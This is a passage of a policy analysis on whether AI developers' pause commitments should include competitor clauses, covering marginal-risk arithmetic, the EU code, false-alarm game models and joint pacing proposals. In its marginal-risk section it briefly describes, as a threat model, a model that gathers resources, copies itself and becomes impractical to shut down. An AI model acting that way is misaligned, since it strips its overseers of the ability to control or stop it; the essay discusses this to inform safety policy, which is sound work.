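A company that writes a pause commitment must guess what future models will be able to do and which protections will be possible. If it guesses wrong, the promise may require something that makes nobody safer. Anthropic gave this as a reason for rewriting its policy, and its experience with biological risk is the clearest example.

Anthropic had expected its capability thresholds to produce agreement about when models became dangerous, but it ended up in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models become available before such a study ends.

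In these cases, Anthropic added the relevant safeguards as a precaution, which it could do because it knew how to build them. If a threshold had required a long pause, the company would have had to stop on evidence that could not persuade anyone else. Competitors could have dismissed the danger and continued.

Some protections may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND, whose highest security level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND describes that level as "currently not possible", and reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. A company that promised to pause until it had such security might have to stop for years, and might need a government's cooperation to resume.

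The security a developer needs also depends on what others do. Under the industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's policy, developers at the most advanced threshold would protect their weights against the strongest plausible attackers, excluding members of a credible safety regime. A developer that pauses alone therefore has to defend against more attackers than it would under a joint agreement, and may take longer to become safe enough to resume.

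Strict promises can also distort a company's judgement of its own models. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so could require very costly protections or a pause. A company that doesn't declare this may not add the protections either.

These are good reasons for some flexibility, but a competitor clause provides only one kind. It lets a company proceed without a protection it can't achieve, but only once a rival has advanced, and it doesn't help the company interpret an ambiguous test when no rival is close. Someone who takes the danger seriously could also draw the opposite conclusion from the RAND example. If nobody can yet protect a model from theft by the most capable states, that may be when a promise to pause should hold.

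### The marginal risk argument

A company that resumes before its model is safe has to explain why going ahead is acceptable. It usually does this by pointing out that its marginal risk is small next to the risks that, in Anthropic's words, are "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The full argument for resuming has four premises:

1. A rival poses a serious risk, or soon will, and the paused developer cannot prevent it.
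2. The developer should judge its decision by the total risk to the world.
3. Resuming would add little to that total.
4. The benefits of resuming would outweigh whatever it adds.

Anthropic openly accepts the premise about total risk, and many people would find it reasonable. If one company's pause makes the world more dangerous, it matters little that the company itself did no harm. But companies are ordinarily responsible for the harm they cause. A factory may not pour poison into a river just because its neighbour already has, even if the added poison makes little difference to the fish. Anthropic partly keeps to this standard by still reporting the absolute risk of its own models.

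#### How much a second developer adds

Suppose a rival's model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the paused developer's model would have an independent 5 per cent chance. The chance that neither causes one is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent. Resuming would therefore raise the total risk from 10 to 14.5 per cent, an increase of nearly half, which is hard to call small.

The total is slightly below 15 per cent because, in half a per cent of cases, both models would cause a catastrophe. The greater this overlap, the less risk the second model adds. If every criminal who misused the second model would otherwise have misused the first just as successfully, the overlap would be complete and the total would stay at 10 per cent.

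Overlap is most plausible for misuse, such as help with making a known biological weapon, and less plausible for a model that acts against its developer's wishes. METR described a model that could gather resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles, and that might become impractical to shut down even if only a few people supported it. Each developer that trains such a model creates another chance of losing control, because one company's model can behave well while another's does not. So a developer that can't show its model is under control can't assume that a rival's model makes the problem irrelevant.

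#### What the benefits would have to achieve

If the risks are independent, the developer can resume without raising the total risk above 10 per cent only if doing so cuts the rival's risk from 10 per cent to about 5.3 per cent. The developer might invent a protection that the rival adopts, or persuade a government to regulate the rival. Either could happen, but cutting a careless competitor's risk almost in half is a lot to expect from one company's return to training.

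The task is much easier for a developer that is already very safe. If its own model carried a 1 per cent risk, cutting the rival's risk from 10 to about 9.1 per cent would be enough. But a developer normally turns to a competitor clause because it cannot meet its own safety requirements, so it is less likely to be very safe. Lowering those requirements could mean that the rival's risk has to fall even further.

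A company might also count benefits unrelated to the rival, such as faster medical research, which could justify some additional risk. But it would then be defending a decision to trade some safety for other benefits, and should not claim that resuming leaves the world as safe as before.

#### What happens when everyone uses the argument

Suppose five developers each carry an independent 5 per cent risk. One goes ahead carelessly, and the other four follow. Each of the four can truthfully say that it adds less than five percentage points to a risk that already exists, but together they raise the total from 5 per cent to about 22.6 per cent.

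The additions also look smaller as the situation gets worse. If other developers had already created a 50 per cent risk, another independent 5 per cent risk would raise the total by only 2.5 points. A company that considered only its own added risk would find it easiest to justify going ahead when the risk was already high.

The weak point in this example is the premise that nobody can prevent the others' risk. Each follower treats the others' decisions as fixed, although the others are watching it and making the same calculation. If the followers could agree to stay paused, they would avoid 17.6 of the 22.6 points. METR's condition that a developer should first exhaust other ways of preventing the danger therefore matters. Without it, a company can call a risk unavoidable without ever having asked its competitors to help avoid it.

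The argument is strongest when one rival will continue regardless of what others do, the dangers overlap heavily, and the paused developer's own model is fairly safe. It is weakest when several similar developers each fear losing control of their models.

### The incentive to find that the addition is small

A company using the marginal risk argument has to estimate the overlap. In the example with two developers, complete overlap leaves the total at 10 per cent, and independence raises it to 14.5 per cent. A company that wants to resume therefore has a motive to assume complete overlap.

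This is the "perverse incentive" that Williams and Freund see in keeping a pause commitment and relying on its exit clause. A company could understate its contribution without lying if its staff made a series of optimistic judgements about how dangerous the rival's model is, how many people already have access to it and how reliably their own remaining safeguards work.

Supporters of a clause can answer that strict promises create a bad incentive too, since a company then gains by underrating its own model. With a clause, the company also gains by overrating the danger from rivals. Outsiders may be better able to check the claim about rivals, at least when independent researchers can test a rival's released model. They have much less chance of checking a claim about an unreleased model.

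Disclosure, and approval by people outside management, can limit the temptation. Anthropic tries to do this by requiring a competitor comparison in its Risk Reports and approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the company publishes how it compared its model with a rival's, critics can challenge the estimate of overlap instead of guessing at the reasons for the decision. The board and the Trust can also question the estimate, and they can refuse to approve the report.

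Anthropic has added other checks that could help. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted reports. Staff can also report suspected violations anonymously. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of any report and has had to approve the reviewers. A trustee who doubted a claim about marginal risk could therefore ask for another opinion even when the policy didn't otherwise require one.

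Williams and Freund welcome the reports but think the system still relies largely on self-reporting. Writing before the April change, they noted that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggested requiring board approval to release any model above a certain level of ability. The board would then vote whether or not marginal risk played a major role, so that question would not have to be settled first. They also doubted that a report admitting unacceptable risk would cause as much public reaction as a pause, so disclosure may inform experts without putting much pressure on the company.

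These checks strengthen the case for a clause, but only for companies that adopt them. They expose bad reasoning to people who can object to it. They work less well if the important facts about a rival are secret, because the board, the Trust and outside reviewers may all have to rely on the same rumours as management.

### How the EU code treats other developers' risk

Under the European Commission's code, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it finds that the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. If the risks are unacceptable, the signatory must add protections and reassess the model before proceeding, and may have to keep it off the market or withdraw it. The rule on proceeding has no exception for a signatory whose rival has released a riskier model. In the earlier example, the signatory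 would have to show that its own 5 per cent risk was acceptable, even though the rival's was 10 per cent.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. The code nevertheless takes account of other developers' models. Signatories can study the capabilities of models already on the market when they analyse a risk. If serious incidents involving similar models, including a rival's, suggest that one of their own may pose an unacceptable risk, they also have to reassess their frameworks, which can lead to stricter precautions.

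Comparison with another model can also reduce a signatory's duties, but usually only if the other model is safe. If a new model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model, its developer does not have to give outside evaluators the access to it that the code otherwise requires after release. By contrast, a competitor clause allows a developer to do less when another model is dangerous.

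The code does accept something like the marginal risk argument for security. It exempts a model from the security commitment if at least one more capable model has weights that anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a weaker model when a stronger one is free. Even a careless rival could create this exemption by publishing the weights of a stronger model. But the exemption covers only security, and it would seldom help a developer at the frontier, whose next model is likely to be stronger than anything freely available.

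Signatories might still find room for marginal reasoning elsewhere, because they write their own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer could claim that dangerous help already available from another model does not stem from its own. But it would have to justify its criteria, include a safety margin and give the EU's AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. It would also have to explain how and why it made any later change. A company could therefore try to loosen its criteria after a rival's release, but the regulator would very likely notice.

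Judging each model separately also has a weakness, because many acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. The chairs who led the code's drafting expected about 5 to 15 companies to have these obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code. If 15 companies each had an independent 5 per cent risk, the combined risk would be about 54 per cent. If the code held each company to 1 per cent, the combined risk would fall to about 14 per cent, which is still more than most people would accept from the whole industry.

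## The case against: the race decides when the pause ends

Critics of competitor clauses expect a pause to end when rivals advance, whatever state the paused model is in. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, came to expect this of Anthropic after it dropped its promise to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he predicted that the company would use worse-behaved rivals as a "basically universal excuse" for going ahead whenever holding back would hurt it. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time despite serious harm to itself.

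Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, had reacted in much the same way to OpenAI's clause a year earlier. "The race to the bottom is speeding up," he told Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. In a race to the bottom, each company lowers its standards because another has, and all end up with standards none would have chosen.

### Some rival is always advancing

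Suppose a paused developer has five rivals, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance in any month of making an advance that meets the trigger. The chance that at least one does so is about 79 per cent within three months and over 99 per cent within a year. If the developer needs a year to make its model safe, the clause will almost certainly let it resume before then. Ordinary progress anywhere in the field is enough for this to happen, without anyone twisting the clause's wording.

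Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a lone pause as an opportunity. He meant this as a reason not to promise such pauses, but it also supports the critics' case. If he is right, a clause that those companies can trigger will seldom hold anyone back for long. He had once suggested a very loose sample clause, which would let a developer drop its commitments if a rival that wasn't keeping them was close to building a more capable model. The rival would not have to be ahead, and nobody would have to find its model dangerous.

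A trigger based on losing the lead is also weak because pausing helps set it off. If the leader is six months ahead and its rivals keep up their pace, a six-month pause will erase its lead and end its duty to wait.

This objection is much weaker against narrow triggers. If only one in ten of the advances in the example involved a dangerous and badly protected system, the chance of a trigger within three months would fall from 79 to about 14 per cent. Anthropic's original exit clause, which covered a rogue state on the verge of causing a global catastrophe, would have applied even more rarely. But these figures are based on treating each advance as independent of the others. If one strong competitor never protects its models properly, almost every major model it builds could satisfy the factual part of OpenAI's trigger, and only OpenAI's other conditions would keep the clause from applying.

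Critics also object to letting a careless rival set the standard. A commenter called aysja, writing under Karnofsky's post, complained that Anthropic "now only promises to be as safe as the least safe company". Mowshowitz likewise wasn't reassured by a company matching its least responsible major rival. Both overstate what Anthropic gave up, since it still plans some protections whatever others do. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to do much better than its worst rival, but he attributes this to the company's choices and doesn't think the policy requires it.

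### An unconditional promise under the same pressure

Supporters reply that deleting the competitor clause would not make a company with such rivals stay paused, because the company would amend an unconditional promise rather than keep it. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, is a severe critic of Anthropic but largely agrees with the supporters on this. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, he argued that the crucial condition in Anthropic's old policy was whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, because they would change the policy if they didn't.

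Rewriting an unconditional promise can take longer than invoking a clause, however. Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic's rewrite in February 2025, a year before the company published it, and called the process very long and effortful. A company can invoke a clause as soon as its leaders agree that a rival has met the trigger, so an unconditional promise might add some months of restraint. It would probably add less than a year, because Anthropic was not paused during its rewrite, and a company that was losing customers would hurry.

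A clause also removes part of the penalty for resuming. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's promises were enforced by the anger people would feel if it broke them. A company that invokes a clause has kept its word, so its critics have less to accuse it of. This objection applies to every clause, since each is meant to make some resumptions legitimate. But a company with a narrow clause would still face the full penalty if it resumed for any other reason.

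### The company that wants to resume interprets the trigger

In his review *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI could easily use its clause as an excuse when it did not really apply, especially if the competitor was well behind. For example, a small rival might release a poorly protected model that only just reaches High capability. OpenAI could then cite that model to justify relaxing the safeguards on a much stronger one of its own, because both would be labelled High. The main obstacle would be the requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully rise, but OpenAI assesses that itself. Its leaders can also decide without the internal advisory group, so the group cannot block them by withholding its advice.

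OpenAI may also have to judge a rival's model by criteria that it would struggle to apply to its own, which would leave it plenty of room to decide that the rival has crossed the threshold. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* (2026), which calls the clause an "escape hatch", argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is hard to apply. One sign of Critical capability is that generational improvements in models arrive five times faster for several months, but OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or say how many months count. Even for training efficiency, which the post considers the best-measured trend, the estimate it cites ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

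Outside groups evaluated the biological and cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but according to the post none evaluated self-improvement. The post proposes that OpenAI should halt once a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person two months, succeeding half of the time, and that an independent body should measure this. The proposal concerns when a pause should start, but the same body could also test a rival's released model when a company wanted to end its pause. It would need the rival's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

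Mowshowitz suggested similar changes to the clause itself. He said OpenAI should have to name the other company, explain exactly what that company had done and why this increased the risk so much, and let a trusted third party check the comparison. He thought such a clause would create good incentives if everyone agreed on what counted as dangerous, because a reckless company would gain less from going first when its competitors could follow.

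Another critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the clause. The review does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, but values the company's promise to share evidence that it has done so. The review also says the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. These critics object mainly to a company judging its own case. Independent checks would address much of their criticism but less of Tegmark's, because he objects to the race itself.

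### How several clauses can set one another off

Even companies that apply their clauses honestly can restart a race that none of them wants. Suppose developers A, B and C have all paused, and each may resume if a rival has resumed or is about to.

1. A hears a rumour that C has restarted training. In fact, C is only running safety tests that need a lot of computing power. A stays paused, but it reserves chips and recalls engineers as a precaution.
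2. B notices A's preparations and concludes that A is about to resume. B's clause covers this, so B starts training.
3. B's restart meets A's trigger, and A resumes.
4. C now has two rivals in training, so it resumes too.

The rumour about C was false when A heard it but is true by the end. A and C invoked their clauses on accurate evidence. B misread A's intentions, but it can point to real preparations. All three are racing again without having broken their promises.

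The risk of restarting the race by mistake depends heavily on the standard of evidence. Suppose four such rumours circulate each year, half of them lead a developer to make preparations, and a rival misreads half of those preparations. Each rumour then has a one in four chance of restarting the race, and the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 68 per cent. If developers had to confirm that a rival was really training, and this caught nine out of ten misreadings, the yearly chance would fall to about 10 per cent.

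The danger is therefore greatest with triggers that rely on forecasts, such as the one in Anthropic's 2025 footnote, which covered a rival that was only on track to pass a threshold. A trigger tied to release would have stopped B from acting on A's preparations, but B might be less willing to pause if it had to wait for a release before resuming.

Safeguards can weaken in a similar way when two developers must each stay more protective than the other. Suppose both have protections that deserve 8 out of 10. Each knows everything about its own protections but only some of what the other does, so it rates the other at 6. Both conclude that the other lacks comparable safeguards, and both drop to 7, believing they are still ahead. Each now rates the other at 5 and drops to 6. After four rounds, both are at 4. A rule against meaningfully raising overall risk, like OpenAI's, ought to stop this,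 but a developer might think each small step harmless.

Mowshowitz anticipated this problem when he worried that two laboratories might each claim that the other was the reckless one. He suggested allowing a developer to use the clause only if its model is no more capable than the rival's and its protections clearly include all of the rival's and at least one more. Even if two developers each believed they were the more protective one, at most one of them could meet the second condition and lower its safeguards.

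### False alarms in the two-developer game

In the earlier game, a fast clause lowered the trust a developer needed before pausing, from 2/3 to 1/4. But in that game, nobody invoked the clause by mistake. If false alarms turn half of all joint pauses into joint racing, the average value of pausing together falls from 4 to 3 for each developer, because joint racing is worth 2.

If p is again the chance that the other developer pauses, a developer can expect 3p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 + 1.5p from pausing. Resuming is still worth 2 + 0.5p, so pausing is better only if p is above 1/2. The clause has then lost more than half of the improvement it brought. The table shows how the result changes with the share of joint pauses that false alarms end.

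| Joint pauses ended by false alarms | Average value of pausing together | Trust needed before pausing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 25% |
| 25% | 3.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 3 | 50% |
| 62.5% | 2.75 | 67% |
| 75% | 2.5 | 100% |

At 62.5 per cent, developers need as much trust as they did without clauses. At 75 per cent, even a developer that is certain the other will hold back gains nothing by pausing.

Developers who already trust each other have the most to lose from these clauses. If false alarms occur in half of all joint pauses, the clause still leads a developer to pause when it is 60 per cent sure that its rival will. But a developer that is 90 per cent sure would have paused anyway, and the clauses reduce its expected payoff from 3.6 to 2.85.

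A pause can fail about half the time even if the companies are not especially careless. If each of two developers has an independent 30 per cent chance of raising a false alarm during the pause, and either alarm ends it, the pause has a 49 per cent chance of surviving. With five developers, each would have to keep its chance of a false alarm below about 13 per cent for the pause to be as likely to survive.

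Any clause can be triggered by a false alarm, because evidence about a rival is never perfect. But much of the damage comes from treating a mistaken resumption as permanent. Suppose that, in a pause planned for 12 months, the developers discover each false alarm after a month and both stop again. Even if half of all joint pauses are interrupted this way, pausing together is worth about 3.9 and the trust needed is only 26 per cent. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's earlier ones have no provision for stopping again after a false alarm.

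The comparison is also slightly biased against clauses. A company without one could hear the same false rumour and amend its promise, so pauses in the game without clauses would not be perfectly safe either. But that company might act more slowly, which would leave more time to discover that the rumour was false.

### What others learn from a clause

A clause can weaken a pause without anyone invoking it. A rival might be considering a joint 12-month pause but expect a clause to end it after three months, with racing for the other nine. The pause would then be worth 2.5 to that rival on average, the same as in the last row of the table, so the rival would have no reason to join, even if it fully trusted the other developer to start pausing. Loose clauses are the most prone to this problem because rivals will expect developers to invoke them early.

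Other companies may also conclude that they can weaken their own promises. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone". Mowshowitz fears that when Anthropic accepts the logic of the race, others will be less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and those who want to press on regardless will feel encouraged. For instance, a safety team at another company that asks for a three-month delay would have to explain why its company should wait when a more cautious one has said it might not.

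The effect could extend to the law. Karnofsky argues that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz uses this point against him, arguing that a company that promises less gives lawmakers less to build on. If lawmakers copied a competitor clause along with the rest of a company's policy, they might create a legal duty to pause that a foreign rival could end by advancing.

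Karnofsky replies that the message is mostly true. He does not believe any frontier company would pause alone for a significant time because of a policy like Anthropic's old one, and he sees little value in hiding this from regulators. Regulators might even conclude that they cannot leave safety to the companies. I. M. J. McInnis, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Karnofsky treats political will too much as something fixed. He wants Anthropic's chief executive to say openly that a pause is possible and desirable, because the leaders of such companies help determine what the public and politicians consider possible.

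Karnofsky defends flexible policies but has doubts about using a clause. He considered keeping Anthropic's old policy until the company had to invoke its exit. He preferred to rewrite the policy early, partly because other developers might see the exit used without public alarm and learn that they could scrap commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. This worry applies to narrow clauses too, although a company would invoke a narrow clause less often and with better evidence of danger.

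A clause could also weaken the motivation of the company's own staff. Mowshowitz worries that a company that never has to stop will invest too little in precautions. In Karnofsky's experience at Anthropic, the threat of stopping did not always help. The company worked urgently towards its ASL-3 protections, which proved achievable, but the next level was so daunting and abstract that the urgency disappeared. A clause could therefore weaken motivation only a little when the required protection is out of reach, and more when the company could achieve it with effort.

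### Pausing alone as a warning

Some critics think a company should sometimes pause even when its rivals will not. Habryka believes Anthropic should stop scaling and focus on campaigning for a general pause. He does not think its old policy should be the reason for stopping, because the company would then seem to have sabotaged itself with a foolish promise and to want everyone else held back. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he added that pausing alone will be the right choice at some point if things are to go well, and guessed that the best moment had already passed.

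A company's pause could work as a warning because it is expensive. Governments can dismiss a company that talks about danger while selling the product, but they may listen to one that gives up revenue and its place at the frontier. A competitor clause would weaken this signal, because the company risks much less by stopping if everyone knows it will resume when a rival catches up.

Another argument is moral and doesn't depend on whether anyone listens. The commenter aysja recalled that Anthropic's first policy rejected the idea that catastrophic risk from its own models was acceptable because other companies' models also posed it. Mowshowitz, too, sees a reasonably strong case that a decent actor does not impose a serious risk of extinction on the planet. Someone who holds this view will reject the marginal risk argument even if the added risk is small, and will object to any clause that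 relies on it, however strict the evidence the clause requires.

Karnofsky accepts that it might one day be right for a company to pause alone, for practical or moral reasons, and has written a private document on the circumstances that would call for it. But he is not confident that he could turn them into a sound commitment. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, a company that paused to raise the alarm would look deluded and spur on its competitors, which would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit.

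He worries more about ambiguous evidence, like the evidence Anthropic encountered in biology. If a company pauses when it can neither show that its model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous, people may decide that the company is raising a false alarm and pay less attention to a later warning. aysja draws the opposite conclusion, that a company should become more cautious when nobody can measure the risk well, because it can't know that it is acting safely.

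Much of the disagreement is about how likely a lone pause is to start a joint one. Suppose a joint pause would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, while the careful company's influence would cut it by one point if the company stayed in the race. If the company would lose all of that influence by pausing alone, a lone pause is worthwhile only if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of starting a joint one. If the company would keep half of its influence while paused, a chance above 5 per cent is enough.

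Karnofsky sees almost no political appetite for slowing AI down, so he would probably put the chance low. Habryka is more hopeful about persuasion. He reports that nearly every policymaker he has seen engage seriously with the subject concludes that preventing the creation of superintelligence is the top priority, and he wants far more effort spent making that case directly.

Under METR's 2023 exit clause, a company could resume scaling but had to admit that doing so was unsafe, which let it give a warning without staying paused. Karnofsky now thinks that METR's wording reflected too much confidence that tests would clearly reveal danger and that policymakers would be willing to act. The company would also be asking governments to believe in an immediate catastrophic danger while continuing to add to it.

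## The case for agreeing restraint jointly and writing the exit narrowly

A developer that pauses alone has to worry about its rivals from the first day. It can avoid this with a matched commitment, which reverses the default of a competitor clause by letting the developer keep working until named rivals agree to pause too. People who prefer this arrangement still want an exit, since somebody may refuse to join or may cheat, but they want it to be hard to use.

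### How matching changes the decision

In the earlier game, a joint pause was worth 4 to each developer, joint racing was worth 2, and being the only one to pause was worth 0. Without clauses, a developer had to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would pause before pausing was the better choice. Now suppose each can sign a promise to pause that takes effect only once both have signed. If both sign, each gets 4. Otherwise neither pauses, and each gets 2. Signing can't leave a developer worse off, so it can sign without trusting the other to do the same.

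Matching also works on a rival that wants the lead above all else and values racing alone at 4.5. That rival can't get the 4.5 by refusing to sign, because the other developer would keep training too, so it would have to sign and then train in secret. If d is the chance that the other developer discovers this in time to resume, cheating is worth 4.5(1 − d) + 2d, which is less than the 4 from an honest pause whenever d is above 20 per cent. With matching, the developers therefore need to trust each other much less, but they need a way to inspect each other's training.

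The drawback is that nobody pauses while the companies negotiate, and they may negotiate indefinitely. Careless drafting can also prevent a pause. If two companies each promise to pause only after the other has, neither will start, so they need a common start date, such as 30 days after the last signature.

The more developers that must join before a pause begins, the more likely it is to be delayed. Suppose a developer will pause only if five named rivals join, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so. The pause then has a 33 per cent chance of starting. If four of the five are enough, the chance rises to 74 per cent. But the pause may then begin with one serious competitor outside it, so the members will probably need an exit in case that competitor pulls ahead.

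A developer that will pause only if others do may never pause at all, even though it could have paused alone for a while. If a lone pause would last three months before a rival triggered the clause, and a matched pause would last 12 months, waiting for a match gives a longer expected pause only if the matched pause has more than a 25 per cent chance of starting. A developer could combine the two approaches by pausing alone for three months, inviting others to join, and extending the pause only if enough of them do.

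A company that goes first can sometimes persuade others to follow. When Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a new model, so this example doesn't show that competitors would follow a company into a pause.

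### The proposals for joint pacing

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Because they asked only for the ability to slow down, their statement has no exit clause and no rule about countries that refuse to take part. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

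In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) proposed three steps. First, each company would admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei made the limits on progress conditional on coordination, and he stressed that pacing does not mean halting training.

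Competition law generally restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, so even willing companies hesitate to make them. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei wants an antitrust waiver for agreements on the rate of progress. The same column describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. Amodei's model for it is SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles.

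Graded levels let governments begin with a commitment that requires little trust. They could also make an exit less drastic. If one country broke the speed limit, the other could suspend that level and still observe the ban on biological weapons.

The speed limit would be hard to inspect. Satellites could count missiles, but The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside could tell the difference, but they may not see everything, even at companies that have invited them. Mowshowitz reported in December, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that laboratories were giving evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

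#### Developers who stay outside

Amodei would deal with outsiders mainly by holding them back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he does not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supports limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against the theft and unauthorised copying of models. If these measures worked, a coalition could stay paused for longer before an outsider caught up, and its members would have less need to resume.

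Chip controls could also make the outsider less willing to join. The New Indian Express contrasts them with a model of a two-country race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In one version, called Trust, both countries prefer to pause but fear that the other will exploit them. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. According to the column, Subversion ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not make it more afraid. The column therefore suggests that sharing evidence of danger with China may matter more than Amodei's essay allows. The two approaches can be combined, but the evidence will not persuade a government that suspects it is a trick to slow it down.

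The first reactions were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a group that excludes much of the world will struggle to verify compliance and to seem legitimate. A closed group could still reduce the danger from its own members, but it would have little access to outside laboratories, where it would most need to check whether a trigger had occurred.

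American experts disagree about how much to ask of China. The think tank IFP wants the US and Chinese governments to use their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* questions whether the talks should aim for mutual limits like those in arms control. If the governments prepare verification without negotiating limits, they would at least be able to verify a pause if they later wanted one.

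#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists the agreement's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. None of these layers limits how fast a company may advance.

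The accord is voluntary, so a signatory that loses interest doesn't need an exit clause. The accord could still help build a joint pause, because the companies agreed to meet and establish common standards, which a pause would need. But Business Standard notes that it doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single test method. If two companies hire different auditors who use different tests, it's hard to tell which company is better protected. The signatories also wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

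#### Binding law and treaties

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law should include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and rules on pacing the frontier. A law would mean that the companies it covers need not wait for one another to volunteer, though foreign developers could still continue. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

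Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. A matched commitment could address the worry about authoritarian states, since it would start only if they joined. It would not address the objection of someone who would refuse even a universal pause because of the benefits it would delay.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the danger of AI more capable than humans. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states agree to postpone such AI until the world has developed and implemented adequate protections, potentially for decades. The agreement would be introduced in stages. MIRI's researchers concede that it would forgo beneficial abilities, give up the American lead in AI, and risk exposing sensitive information through inspections.

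A competitor clause would fit badly into such a treaty. If an outsider began building superintelligence, members who built it too would multiply the danger the treaty was meant to prevent. People who think any premature superintelligence could be fatal have reason to stop the outsider instead of releasing the members from their commitments. An exit makes more sense when the dangers are smaller or overlap with those a rival has already created, for example when a rival's unprotected model already helps criminals and a member wants a comparable model for defence.

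### Making the exit narrow

A coalition can answer several of the objections to competitor clauses by changing their wording, although most of the changes also cost something.

Critics object that some rival will almost always be advancing. The agreement can address this by letting members resume only when a rival crosses a set danger threshold without the required safeguards. Ordinary progress, a popular product or a lost lead would not count. Members could then not resume if a careful outsider overtook them, which makes joining riskier. The coalition should invite that outsider to join, because it already meets the agreement's safety standard and members may be tempted to leave if they are losing customers to it.

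An outside body can confirm that the trigger has been met, so that a company that wants to resume doesn't decide this itself. The same concern applies to whoever designs that body. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace Amodei wants to manage. A leading company might prefer rules that preserve its lead, so an assessor it selected and paid would do little to reassure its competitors.

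When most reports of a dangerous rival are false, even a fairly accurate assessor can confirm many false ones. Suppose one report in ten is true, and the assessor confirms 90 per cent of true reports and 10 per cent of false ones. Out of 100 reports, it would confirm nine true ones and nine false ones, so half its confirmations would be wrong. If the coalition also required confirmation from a second, independent assessor of the same accuracy, about eight true reports and one false one would pass both. The second assessor helps only if it has its own evidence, because two teams reading the same leaked memo are likely to make the same mistake.

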